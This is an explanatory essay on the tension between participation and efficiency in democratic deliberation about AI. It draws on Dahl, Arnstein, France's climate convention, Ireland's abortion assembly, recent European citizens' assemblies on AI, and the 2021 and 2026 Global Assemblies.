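# Democratic deliberation about the future of AI at global scale, and the tension between participation and efficiency

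## What democratic deliberation is and why it takes time

Democratic deliberation is discussion in which people hear evidence, give each other reasons and may change their minds before they decide something together. Governments have tried it mainly on national and local questions, often through citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people learn about a subject, deliberate on it and make recommendations over days or months. The organisers pick the members by sortition, a lottery usually balanced by age, sex, place and education. By November 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 such assemblies, according to DemocracyNext, a group that promotes them. Decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to make this way, because they affect people in every country and AI companies release new systems within months.

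### Who decides now, and who claims a say

A few companies, and the governments that could restrain them, make the decisions about frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. Company staff choose what to build, when to release it and which requests it should refuse. Dario Amodei, who heads one of these companies, Anthropic, told a CBS interviewer that he was deeply uncomfortable with decisions made "by a few companies, by a few people". Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) reprints the exchange and argues against putting technology to a vote.

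Anthropic publishes the principles that are meant to guide its Claude models. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that publication lets readers learn what the company chose but does not make the choice democratic, because no democratic body had the authority to choose differently. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) similarly criticises American officials and executives for settling matters in closed meetings, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow for safeguards. The poll covers only one country and does not measure whether people who want rules would give up their time to help write them.

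People in other countries can appeal to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the earth. Some regions get milder weather and others get worse storms, but people outside the United States have no democratic means of objecting. The release of a frontier AI system is similar, because a company in California makes the decision, and a translator in Nairobi may lose her work or gain a good tutor for her children.

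Writers disagree about how far the principle reaches. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom to include, but he applied it only to governments and saw that it had awkward consequences. Latin Americans, for instance, could claim a vote in United States elections. Fung and Gray report that the philosopher Robert Goodin accepts such consequences and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. Others would give people influence in proportion to how much they stand to gain or lose, or would only require decision-makers to examine the effects on outsiders. Several writers extend the principle to companies, and without that extension it would not cover most decisions about frontier AI.

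Under a rival view, the all-subjected principle, only those who must obey a law should have a say over it, so the translator in Nairobi would have no claim to influence American AI law. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties in even the best version of this view and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle. If they are right, she has a claim to some kind of influence, though neither principle specifies what kind.

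### Four ways to put one question

Suppose the question is whether a company must wait for an outside safety test before it releases a new frontier system.

In a consultation, a ministry invites people to send in their views, but the respondents don't discuss them with each other and the ministry has no duty to follow them. It might publish a draft rule, accept comments for eight weeks and read what arrives, possibly from thousands of people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, observe that in such comment periods people broadcast their views without engaging with anyone else's, and that agencies struggle to find the useful material among many near-duplicates.

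A vote on the same question gives every adult one vote and can bind the government, but the options are fixed beforehand. Someone who would accept a two-week test but not a six-month one cannot express that on the ballot, and voters do not have to explain their choice to anyone who disagrees.

In a stakeholder process, organisations such as companies, campaign groups and universities bargain on behalf of the interests they represent. If the companies offer two weeks and the campaigners ask for six months, for example, they settle somewhere in between. The delegates know the subject and can commit their members to the agreement. People whom no organisation represents are left out.

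To hold a deliberation, the ministry might invite a hundred people, chosen by lottery, to meet over several weekends. They question an engineer about what the tests can detect and a doctor about the treatments that a delay might hold up. A member who first opposed any waiting period may come to accept a short one, and the group may end with a rule that nobody had in mind at the start, such as a brief test for most systems and a longer one for those that fail it. Researchers can measure such shifts with a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample before and after it deliberates. In practice the methods mix, since most assemblies vote at the end and organisations sometimes persuade each other instead of trading.

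### Power and attendance

A hundred people can deliberate without anyone being obliged to listen to them. Participation is direct involvement in a decision by the people it affects, and one can measure it by how many take part, for how long and with how much power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on the Model Cities programme for poor American neighbourhoods, focused on power, ranking eight kinds of participation by how far citizens determine the result.

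On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people's support or to correct their supposed failings. Arnstein did not count these as participation. She used the term tokenism for the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, because citizens hear, speak or advise but officials still decide. Citizens have real power on the top three rungs, and it grows with each one. In partnership they negotiate with officials, under delegated power they hold most of the seats on a deciding body, and under citizen control they run the programme.

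Arnstein's scale ranks participation by how much power citizens have, regardless of turnout. At a meeting in New Haven, officials told a large and mostly hostile crowd that its presence was an example of participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands on whether people wanted a health clinic. On this scale, a million replies to an AI company's questionnaire would rank below a board of ten citizens who could stop a release. But her own evidence is more favourable to consultation than her label for it. In Denver, planners had intended to teach poor residents to be better consumers. The residents told them that the overpriced local shops also gave credit and cashed cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

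Arnstein admitted that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The second point matters more at global scale. The ladder ranks how much power citizens have relative to officials, regardless of which citizens have it, so a board with full control over a release would stand near the top even if all ten members came from one country.

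Two more terms help show where power lies in a process. The mandate is the authority a process receives beforehand, including which question it may answer and what must happen to the answer. Uptake is what those in power do with the result. New Haven's show of hands had almost no mandate, while Denver's planners acted on the result without having promised to.

### Three meanings of efficiency

Efficiency means reaching a decision of a given quality with less time, money or effort, and complaints about inefficiency may concern any of these. Amodei was concerned about time when he said that legislatures might one day have input into Claude's principles, but that he would not do it today because the legislative process is too slow. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the remark critically. Organisers also worry about money, because they need trained facilitators,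 venues and payments for participants. Enríquez and colleagues note that these costs limit even well-funded deliberative polls to a few hundred people.

The remaining sense of efficiency is the quality of the decision for the effort spent, and a fast, cheap method can do badly by this measure. Arnstein describes survey after survey in which poor mothers listed small playgrounds as their top priority. Most didn't know what else was on offer, and she suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes improving quality by having the public set values and priorities for AI while experts work out the technical means. This would let the public spend its time on questions where it has something to add, but people often dispute which AI questions are about values and which are technical,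 and some, such as how long a safety test should last, are both.

### Dahl's dilemma and the arithmetic of talk

Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, explains the conflict between participation and effectiveness in terms of size. Citizens of a small political unit can take part directly and need to delegate little. A large unit can deal with more of the problems that matter to its citizens, but they must leave most decisions to representatives. For example, a town meeting on frontier AI could let every resident speak, but its resolution would not bind any of the developers.

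The dilemma rests on Dahl's calculation of how long a meeting would last if everyone attended and each person spoke in turn for ten minutes. The last row of the table extends this calculation to the world's population.

| People | Speaking time at ten minutes each | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | less than 1 |
| 100 | about 17 hours | 2 |
| 1,000 | 167 hours | 21 |
| 10,000 | 1,667 hours | 208 |
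| 8 billion | about 152,000 years without a break | 167 million |

The total time people spend grows faster than the length of the deliberation, because everyone who is not speaking is listening. A hundred people spend about 1,700 hours in total, and doubling the group quadruples that.

Electing representatives does not remove the time constraint. A member of the United States Congress who spent ten minutes with each adult in the district would need more than twenty years of eight-hour days.

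Dahl knew that most people at a meeting do not want to speak. He cites a study of the records of 1,129 Vermont town meetings, in which an average of 139 people attended at the peak and 45 spoke. The meetings lasted almost four hours, or about five minutes per speaker. Meetings are shorter when most people stay silent, but those who speak then become unelected representatives of those who don't, and nothing ensures that the two groups are similar.

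In another respect, the sum underestimates the time needed, because it leaves out learning. newDemocracy (2020), an Australian organisation that runs deliberative processes, tells organisers to give participants time to request information, wait for it, digest it, and talk with their wider community. Enríquez and colleagues go further and say that understanding other views and revising one's own cannot be rushed without losing the change of mind that makes deliberation worthwhile.

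Dahl doubted that international organisations of any kind could be democratic. Citizens would need to follow international decisions about as closely as national ones, and politicians would have to compete for their support across borders. If every person had an equal vote, large countries could always outvote small ones, but any protection for small countries would make votes unequal. He expected political and bureaucratic elites to keep deciding most things by bargaining. His main evidence was the European Union, which has an elected parliament but still settles its crucial decisions mainly this way. Part of his argument doesn't apply to an advisory assembly chosen by lot, which needs no competing politicians, but the problem of control remains because someone must still make companies and states act on the assembly's advice.

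### Ways round the arithmetic

Every method of large-scale deliberation avoids letting eight billion people speak in turn, and each pays for it with something.

The most common solution is to choose a sample of people. A hundred people can each speak for ten minutes in two days, and citizens' assemblies typically have between 50 and 200 members. But in a worldwide lottery for a hundred seats, each person's chance of being chosen is one in 80 million, and everyone else gives up their part in the discussion. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont calls this "blind deference" because people outside the room would have to accept conclusions whose reasoning they did not share, from members they did not choose and cannot remove. She thinks such bodies should inform public debate but not make decisions. DemocracyNext answers that nobody can take part in every decision,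 and that a lottery at least rotates the privilege of taking part.

Another way is to split people into small groups that talk at the same time. Eight billion people in groups of ten would all have spoken after 100 minutes. If each group then sent one member to a new group of ten, and this was repeated, humanity would finish in ten rounds, or about 17 hours of meetings. But people would no longer share one conversation. Nine in ten would drop out after the first round, having heard only nine others, and in the last round eight people would speak for a billion each. The first round alone would also take some 13 billion hours of people's time. Vlahos (2026), in *Why Millions Can Deliberate*, regards those hours as the true obstacle. He argues that millions could deliberate if societies paid for civic time as they do for jury service, and that small assemblies are a workaround for the working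 week. He is persuasive about who can afford to attend, but paying people would not shorten a meeting in which everybody hears everybody.

Organisers can also replace talk with votes on short statements. On a platform such as Pol.is, participants write brief opinions and agree or disagree with other people's, and software groups people who vote alike. Nobody has to wait for a turn to speak, so adding participants hardly lengthens the process. Pol.is allows no direct replies, which prevents quarrels but also most answers to an argument. A participant can find out that many people reject her view of safety tests without learning why, so the result is closer to a detailed opinion survey than to a discussion.

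AI mediation uses AI systems to moderate discussion, summarise participants' contributions or draft common statements from them. Such a system can read a thousand more comments in little extra time. Some designers would also have an AI agent speak in a participant's place. The weak point of AI mediation is accuracy. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that AI summaries under-represent minority views and change with the order in which comments are entered. They also distinguish software that finds agreement among participants' statements from software that writes the agreement itself, which risks doing the participants' work for them.

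Long before such systems existed, Goodin proposed that citizens represent one another in their own minds, by imagining what various other people would say about a proposal. This takes no meeting time. But people can only imagine their neighbours saying what they already think those neighbours would say. An AI agent that speaks for someone from a profile has a similar limit, because it cannot report a change of mind that the person has not yet had.

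## National citizens' assemblies, from climate policy to AI

Dahl calculated that a large group doesn't have time for everyone to speak. National citizens' assemblies avoid this problem by convening a sample of citizens, who report to whoever convened them. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, had an unusually broad question and an unusually firm promise from the president, and it published how its members voted.

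### How the French convention worked

President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention in April 2019, after months of protest by the Yellow Vests, a movement that began in opposition to a higher fuel tax. The prime minister asked the members how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Two of the organisers explain in Terra Nova's *Citizen's Climate Convention* that the members had to propose measures already worded as laws or regulations, whereas most earlier assemblies had to settle an existing controversy or state general principles.

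Organisers recruited the convention's 150 members by calling randomly generated telephone numbers. The advisory council that hosted the convention expected to call about 300,000 people, or 2,000 for each seat (CESE, *Convention citoyenne pour le climat*, 2019). Although nobody could volunteer, the people called could refuse, and those who care about the climate are more likely to accept.

*Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisers elsewhere usually correct for refusals. They send out thousands of invitations, then draw the panel at random from those who accept, within quotas. On a panel of 100 in Wisconsin, for instance, the quotas might require 40 to 44 Democrats and 30 to 36 graduates. Dropouts can still upset this balance before the first meeting. In data from 25 American and Canadian assemblies,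 young people, racial minorities and people with little education or insecure housing dropped out more often than others, so organisers keep alternates ready. The two French organisers recommend that selection also consider people's views on the subject.

The convention met for seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. A pension strike and the Covid outbreak disrupted the timetable (Giraudet, 2023), and more than three months separated the last two sessions. Members questioned scientists, business representatives, campaigners and officials. They divided into five groups, on consumption, production and work, travel, housing, and food. Facilitators ran the discussions, and a committee of 17, including two convention members drawn by lot, oversaw the programme.

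A support group of specialists rated the proposals' likely effect on emissions from one to three stars, and a committee of lawyers turned the proposals into amendments to French law. The lawyers sometimes had to settle points that the members had left open. When the members' travel group wanted to keep high-emission vehicles out of city centres, for example, the lawyers pointed out that French law doesn't define a city centre, and they applied the ban to built-up areas instead. In *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) studied how much the members really decided. They concluded, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, that the steering bodies had a significant influence but left the citizens free to choose.

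At the end, the members voted on 149 proposals grouped into about 50 objectives. They then adopted the whole report, with 95% in favour.

The citizens' convention cost 5,974,675 euros, or about 40,000 euros for each member, according to the government's reply to *Coût de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, a question from the member of parliament Charles Sitzenstuhl. Members received 86.04 euros a day, the rate for jurors, and 10.03 euros an hour for lost earnings. These payments, similar to those that Vlahos proposes for civic time in general, made up only 8% of the total, while facilitation, logistics and staff took 63%. If a society paid millions of people to deliberate, the payments would therefore be only a small part of the cost, unless it could run the meetings much more cheaply.

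### One proposal adopted and one rejected

The travel group of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2020) wanted to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h. In its final report, the Convention estimated that this would cut motorway emissions by 20% on average and save drivers 1.40 euros in fuel per 100 km. Journeys would take four to eight minutes longer per hour of driving, and the group expected people to resent the loss of time and freedom.

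The group had already dropped from its plan a cut from 110 to 100 km/h on other fast roads, because drivers might have moved to smaller roads. It also kept milder options in reserve, such as higher tolls for people who drove at 130 km/h and lower tolls for those who drove at 110.

The convention adopted the new limit by 59.7% to 40.3%. Nine members objected on record that drivers would ignore it and that it would do nothing about the emissions of electric cars. Eight members, including one of those nine, asked for 120 km/h instead. The convention printed both opinions beside the proposal, so the government could see that a middle position had some support.

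The members rejected a shorter working week by 65% to 35%. The group on production and work wanted to cut the legal week from 35 to 28 hours without loss of pay, so that people would produce, consume and travel less. It proposed raising the hourly minimum wage by 20% to make up the difference, although 28 hours at the higher rate would have paid 4% less than 35 hours at the old one.

The support group could not estimate the effect on emissions. It reasoned that people would keep buying about as much as before if their wages stayed the same. The working group conceded that people with more free time might fly more. The lawyers objected that the proposal had no starting date and that the constitution required employers and unions to negotiate first. Thirteen members asked for a separate convention on work.

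A majority thus accepted an inconvenience with a measurable effect on emissions and rejected a benefit whose effect on emissions nobody could measure. The members took their mandate seriously and did not approve everything the groups sent them. But few objectives divided them this much, and 98% voted for labels showing the carbon impact of products.

### From the president's promise to the law

Macron had promised to submit the convention's proposals "without a filter" to a referendum or a vote in Parliament, or to put them into effect directly by regulation. The organisers credit this promise with keeping attendance high and giving members a sense of mission. Strictly, he had promised only to pass the proposals on unaltered, and he could not promise that Parliament would adopt them. The organisers themselves describe such conventions as purely consultative. The members understood this. One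 of them, Amandine Roggeman, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that some of the proposals would take effect through the deputies. But the members also wrote in their conclusion that the convention's success would depend largely on whether the government kept its word and did not reword or adapt what they had written.

Macron replied on 29 June 2020, eight days after the members had adopted their report. He accepted all but three of the 149 proposals, rejecting a tax on dividends, a change to the preamble of the constitution and the 110 km/h speed limit on motorways.

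The government then negotiated and rewrote many of the others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a low-carbon alternative took less than four hours, but the Climate and Resilience Act of August 2021 set the threshold at two and a half hours. They also asked for a referendum on adding environmental protection to the first article of the constitution, but it never took place because the two chambers of Parliament could not agree on the wording.

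When the government presented its bill in February 2021, the members met once more to assess it. They gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its use of their proposals. People tend to judge harshly what others do with their work, and the convention had considerable influence by the usual standards of advisory bodies, but the members were grading the government against what it had promised.

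The process took 28 months from Macron's announcement to the law, and the public played little part in it. Giraudet and colleagues found that the convention produced consensus among its members but won little support outside it, and they called for firmer rules on what must happen to an assembly's proposals. Such rules would help hold the government to account but would not necessarily win public support. Lafont's objection to blind deference applies here, since other citizens had not spent nine months hearing the reasons for a lower speed limit.

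### What a referendum changed in Ireland

Ireland's government had promised less when it set up an assembly of 99 citizens in 2016, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. It undertook to respond to each recommendation and to publish a timetable for any referendum it approved. Terra Nova points out that the Irish promise therefore did include a filter.

Among other subjects, the assembly considered the constitutional clause that gave an unborn child a right to life equal to its mother's and so ruled out almost all abortions. In April 2017, 64% of the members recommended making abortion lawful without restriction as to reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and the government put repeal of the clause to a referendum. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the repeal.

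The referendum was binding because Ireland can change its constitution only by popular vote. This gave the assembly a different role from the French one. Voters made the final decision, so the members did not have to rely on a politician's goodwill at that step or decide on anyone else's behalf. Voters had a year to hear the arguments and could reject the assembly's conclusion. The two percentages are very close, which suggests that the assembly had anticipated what an informed public would decide. They don't measure quite the same thing, though, since the members voted on the grounds for abortion and the public voted on whether to remove a clause.

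Referendums suit some assembly proposals better than others. A voter can say yes or no to removing a clause, but hardly to 149 climate measures, and no referendum followed the same Irish assembly's work on climate change or the ageing of the population. A proposal can also fail even when a referendum is guaranteed. The government of British Columbia promised a referendum on whatever electoral reform its 2004 citizens' assembly proposed. In the 2005 referendum, 57.7% voted in favour, just short of the 60% the government had required.

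### Assemblies on AI

Few questions about AI are as clear-cut as the Irish one. Organisers of three recent European processes either asked people broadly what should happen with AI or included it in a larger subject. These processes also had less time than the French assembly.

| Process | People | Days in session | Person-days | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French climate convention, 2019–2020 | 150 | 21 | 3,150 | 149 |
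| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | 4 | 160 | 20 |
| Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, 2026 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 16 |
| EU panel on democratic resilience, 2026 | about 150 | 9 | 1,350 | 23 |

#### French-speaking Switzerland

The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held its assembly over two weekends in November 2025. According to the centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 filled in a survey and 177, about one in forty of those invited, were willing to attend for four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 participants.

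Graduates made up 44% of the survey's respondents and 49% of the volunteers, but the lottery reduced their share to 37.5% of the assembly. The lottery did less to correct the political imbalance among volunteers. People who placed themselves well to the right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the assembly.

On the first weekend, the members heard from experts and two members of the federal parliament, and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the second, they had to agree on five, so they merged some and dropped one as a separate theme. They then split into groups to draft proposals. The full assembly debated the drafts, voted to settle competing ones and edited the wording together on a large screen. The proposals included a new federal office for AI and new technologies to define and carry out a national strategy, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes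 lasting job losses. Unlike with the French speed limit, outsiders can't tell whether the levy passed easily or narrowly, because EPFL did not publish vote counts with the proposals.

EPFL, which had a stake in the subject, funded the assembly together with a foundation, and its own professor Marcel Salathé gave the introductory lecture. The members proposed lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as one of the examples, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is reassuring about the tone of the event, but participants cannot easily judge what an organiser has left out. The members may also have been inclined to trust EPFL from the start, since respondents to the survey beforehand trusted universities more than technology companies to develop AI responsibly (57% against 10%).

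No public authority had committed to respond to the proposals. In the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the organisers offer the results as a "compass" for policymakers and civil society. In the final report, they say only that they will circulate the proposals and explore ways to feed them into future debates, and they report no official reply. The French members, by contrast, could hold their government to Macron's promise, despite its faults.

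#### Edinburgh

The University of Edinburgh's Data and AI Exchange, held on 26 March 2026, was a stakeholder process that borrowed methods from citizens' assemblies. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026) lists 99 participants from government, health care, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They sat at 13 tables of seven or eight, in groups small enough for everyone to speak.

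Oliver Escobar, the professor who designed the event, said it was "deliberately slowed down" because people lose real deliberation when they optimise everything for efficiency. One day is still short for discussing infrastructure, health, education and ethics. The participants did not settle whether Britain needs its own AI infrastructure. As a compromise for the time being, they agreed that the UK should help fund any AI model the EU develops, to gain some influence over its design.

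In its main recommendation on participation, Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls on the UK government to set up a properly resourced, standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. It cites a survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. A permanent body could return to a subject as the technology changed, whereas the French convention had to answer once and disband. But the university wrote the recommendations itself, "shaped by" the discussions, and named itself as the assembly's institutional partner. It also asked for long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which it hosts. The participants may well have wanted all this, but they did not vote on the text, so nobody can separate their wishes from the university's. The institute reports no reply from the UK or Scottish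 government.

#### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, called the European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience to support its strategy for protecting democracy. The Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe* describes how recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places in all 27 member states. A lottery among those interested then selected 150 people. Visiting in person may reach people who would ignore a letter or a call from an unknown number, though they still have to give up three weekends.

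The panel met in Brussels in September 2026, online in October and in Brussels again in November. Missions Publiques, a French company, ran it with a German partner and describes its design in *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*. Interpreters covered 24 languages so that each member could speak their own. Experts advised the members as they moved from personal experience to shared priorities and then to recommendations, which the whole panel voted on. The interpreting removes one practical objection to deliberation across borders, but the members all live under the same EU institutions, and people outside the EU had no seat.

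AI was one of the panel's many subjects, along with political transparency, social media, education and inequality. The panel delivered 23 recommendations, and The Brussels Times reports that those on information and technology call for reliable information, safer online spaces and better media literacy. These aims are much broader than a new speed limit or a federal office, and they leave the Commission to decide how to achieve them.

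The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, responded at once. She called the contributions "thoughtful and valuable" and said they reinforced its commitment to safer and more trustworthy online spaces. The Commission added that the proposals would inform its work on democratic resilience. In the statements the newspaper quotes, neither Virkkunen nor her colleague Michael McGrath promised to adopt any particular recommendation or to explain rejecting one.

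## The Global Assemblies of 2021 and 2026

Two citizens' assemblies have tried to draw their members from the whole world, one on the climate in 2021 and one on food and climate in 2026. Both met online, and they are the closest working models for the world assembly on AI that some organisations propose.

The 2021 Global Assembly asked how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. Its members met for 68 hours over 11 weeks and wrote a People's Declaration for COP26, that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from the *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) and the organisers' summary (Global Assembly, 2022).

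### From a map to a member

Nobody has a list of the world's inhabitants to draw names from, so the organisers drew places first. In July 2021 a computer program picked 100 points on a map of the world. Areas with more people were more likely to contain a point, and a cap stopped the most populous countries from getting more than their share. The points fell in 49 countries and territories, with 18 each in China and India, five in the United States and four in Indonesia. The organisers streamed the draw live and published the code.

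They then used an open call, their own contacts and cold calls to look for a local organisation near each point to act as "community host". Each host had to find a few willing people within 200 kilometres of the point. The hosts put forward 675 candidates. A final lottery picked one for each point, so that the group would match the world's population in gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

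The members closely matched the world's population. Half were women, and 32% had never gone to school or had left before age 12, almost exactly the world's share. Before the assembly, 60% considered climate change a global crisis, against a target of 59%.

Local recruitment was the weak point. Hosts were supposed to avoid anyone they knew directly, but some members told the evaluators that they had met their host on a language course, and others called their host a friend. Hosts had trouble recruiting strangers because Covid lockdowns ruled out knocking on doors in many places, and approaching people about a political event was hard under authoritarian governments. A host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to stop people in the street. Curato and colleagues also point out that close-knit communities may have no strangers to ask.

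The lottery therefore chose places at random, but people within them were chosen much less randomly. People who know the staff of a campaign group probably share more of its outlook than their neighbours do, and balancing the final group by age and gender doesn't correct for that. EPFL could at least compare its volunteers with the other people who answered its survey.

The organisers of the 2026 assembly used the same three steps, with one change. According to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026), they weighted the map by population but tilted it slightly towards regions that climate change threatens. In 2021, Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands had received no points. People no longer had equal chances of selection because of the tilt, which follows the version of the all-affected principle that gives people influence in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose.

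### What a hundred people can represent

A group of 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany, makes up 1% of humanity. If organisers drew 100 people purely at random, the chance of including nobody from that group would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of including exactly one person from it would also be about 37%, and the chance of including two or more would be about 26%. The organisers would need to draw about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

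In the 2021 draw, Japan and Mexico, with more than 120 million people each, received no point, and neither did Vietnam, while Singapore, with 0.07% of the world's population, received one. Such omissions can happen without any error, since under simple random choice a country of Japan's size would receive no point about one time in five.

A small sample also limits how much a vote can tell us about world opinion. If half of humanity supports a proposal, the share of supporters among 100 randomly chosen people has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so a vote of 55 to 45 would not show which side had a majority in the world. Halving the margin takes four times as many members. The size of the population hardly matters, so 100 people represent the world about as precisely as they would represent Switzerland. But the five members from the United States are too few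 to show almost anything about American opinion.

These figures assume purely random selection. Organisers can improve representation on any characteristic they balance, such as region or age, but they can't balance everything. An age quota doesn't ensure that a religious minority or people with a particular illness are represented. The formulas also leave out the error that hosts introduce when they recruit acquaintances. After 11 weeks of study, the members were no longer a cross-section of opinion. At best, their votes showed what other people might think after hearing the same evidence and discussion.

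An assembly arguably needs a wide range of reasons more than exact proportions, since a single farmer can explain to everyone else what a drought does to a harvest. This is a good reason to include small groups, but it doesn't help the groups that the lottery leaves out.

The organisers tried to reach more people through community assemblies, which anyone could hold using the same learning materials. About 1,300 people in at least 41 countries took part, for three to eight hours each. These participants were self-selected, however, and the organisers admit that they still need to develop the connection between these meetings and the main assembly.

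### Languages, time zones, pay and internet access

The Global Assembly raised 972,535 dollars in 2021, mostly from charitable foundations, against a target of 1.2 million. That is less than 10,000 dollars per member, whereas the French climate convention cost about 40,000 euros per member. The French members spent more than twice as long in session, but the global figure also covers the community assemblies and some art projects. Meeting online saved the cost of flights and hotels, and volunteers did part of the work, including some translation of scientific material.

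English was the common language, and 64% of the members needed a translator. The hosts arranged the translation, and its quality varied. One member in South Asia, who understood Hindi, noticed that the man translating for a Hindi speaker was giving opinions she had not expressed. More often, translators reduced a long story to a single sentence because time was short. English speakers seemed more confident and appeared to dominate some conversations.

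The organisers dealt with time zones by putting members into groups of four to six who could meet at the same time of day. These groups ran in at least ten time slots. Everyone met on Saturdays at noon Universal Time, which is evening in Beijing and morning in New York. This spared most people a meeting in the middle of the night, but members spent most of their time with people at similar longitudes, and even the Saturday sessions took place largely in small groups.

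Many groups met in the evening, which was a convenient time in some countries but a dangerous one in others. A member in a Central African conflict zone asked the translator to come to their home to avoid breaking the curfew. In South America, a woman travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to use her host's internet connection, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Other members borrowed generators because their power supply kept failing. The hosts lent tablets and kept their offices open late, but anyone whose connection dropped still missed part of the discussion.

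Each member's stipend was $600, or about $9 for each hour in session. Equal pay did not leave members equally well off, because the money bought much more in some countries than in others and some members had to spend it on equipment or a safe place to connect from. In a few cases the money never reached the member. The stipends came to about 6% of the funds raised, close to the French convention's 8%.

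Of the 100 planned members, 99 took part and 98 stayed to the end. This is remarkable for such a long process, especially since poorer and less educated people tend to drop out of North American assemblies. The hosts probably deserve much of the credit. One gave vitamins to a member exhausted by late sessions and early shifts, and another bought a member new clothes so he would feel at ease on camera. But a member who relied on one organisation for the invitation, the connection, the translation and the pay was poorly placed to complain about that organisation. The assembly had no independent body to hear grievances, and several of the organisers' regional coordinators and hosts said they did not know who was in charge.

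### More learning than deliberation

Curato and colleagues conclude that the assembly's members learned a great deal about climate change but did much less deliberating. The researchers saw a few deliberative exchanges, for instance about how quickly to phase out coal, but members mostly gave their views in turn without responding to one another's reasons.

Many members compared the assembly to a classroom and regarded the facilitators as teachers. Some facilitators acted like teachers, questioning each person in turn or having members read aloud from the information booklet. A member from Central Africa told the evaluators that they trusted information only from the experts and the facilitator, not from other members. One facilitator found that when people were asked what they thought, they repeated the booklet in different words.

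Politeness also hindered deliberation, because members could hardly make concessions to one another on conflicts that nobody mentioned. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal power plant on the island where they lived, but kept quiet to spare the feelings of a Chinese member of the group. The group lost a chance to discuss who should answer for pollution that one country's companies cause in another.

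The same lack of friction affected the results. One of the main recommendations was to make ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature, a crime. The groups supported it on grounds of fairness but did not closely examine how such a law would work or whether it would be effective. The French convention had lawyers to raise such questions.

#### Experts and facilitators

A committee of nine experts advised on the assembly's question, witnesses and learning materials. It chose to focus on what the world could do within five years, which left little room for degrowth, the idea that rich economies should produce and consume less. The committee also paid more attention to cutting emissions than to adapting to a hotter climate.

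The members' discussions had the same gaps. The evaluators heard no fundamental criticism of capitalism in the sessions they studied and little about adaptation, although most of the members they interviewed had lived through severe effects of climate change. They also heard no denial of climate change, even though 32% of the members had said beforehand that it was not a global crisis.

The evaluators suspect that the experts' choices explain part of this, but call that a conjecture. Most people in the world may also think about climate policy in conventional terms. Finding out would require giving a similar group different materials and comparing the two groups. The format certainly favoured the experts, since most spoke in recorded videos and the members had only one chance to question two of them live.

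The facilitators had less freedom than the classroom comparison suggests. They worked from a detailed script, which some called their "bible", and several did not know why the organisers had chosen its topics. Some still added their own interpretations of the evidence, and occasionally their own values. When facilitators complained that parts of the plan were not working, the organisers changed it. For example, some groups stopped using a complicated digital whiteboard because most members had joined by phone.

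Haste explains some of these problems. The organisers were still raising money and building the process while they ran it. One recalled cutting short a discussion about different ways of learning because there was "no time" for it, and the team kept to materials that were mostly text. Preparing faster saved time before the assembly but made the members' 68 hours less productive.

#### How far to trust the evaluation

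The evaluators had some ties to the assembly. Nicole Curato, the lead author, had chaired one of its advisory committees, and the European Climate Foundation helped pay for both the assembly and the evaluation. After a complaint about Curato's two roles, the University of Canberra obtained an external assessment, which found no case to answer. The evaluation is so critical of the assembly that favouritism seems a minor worry.

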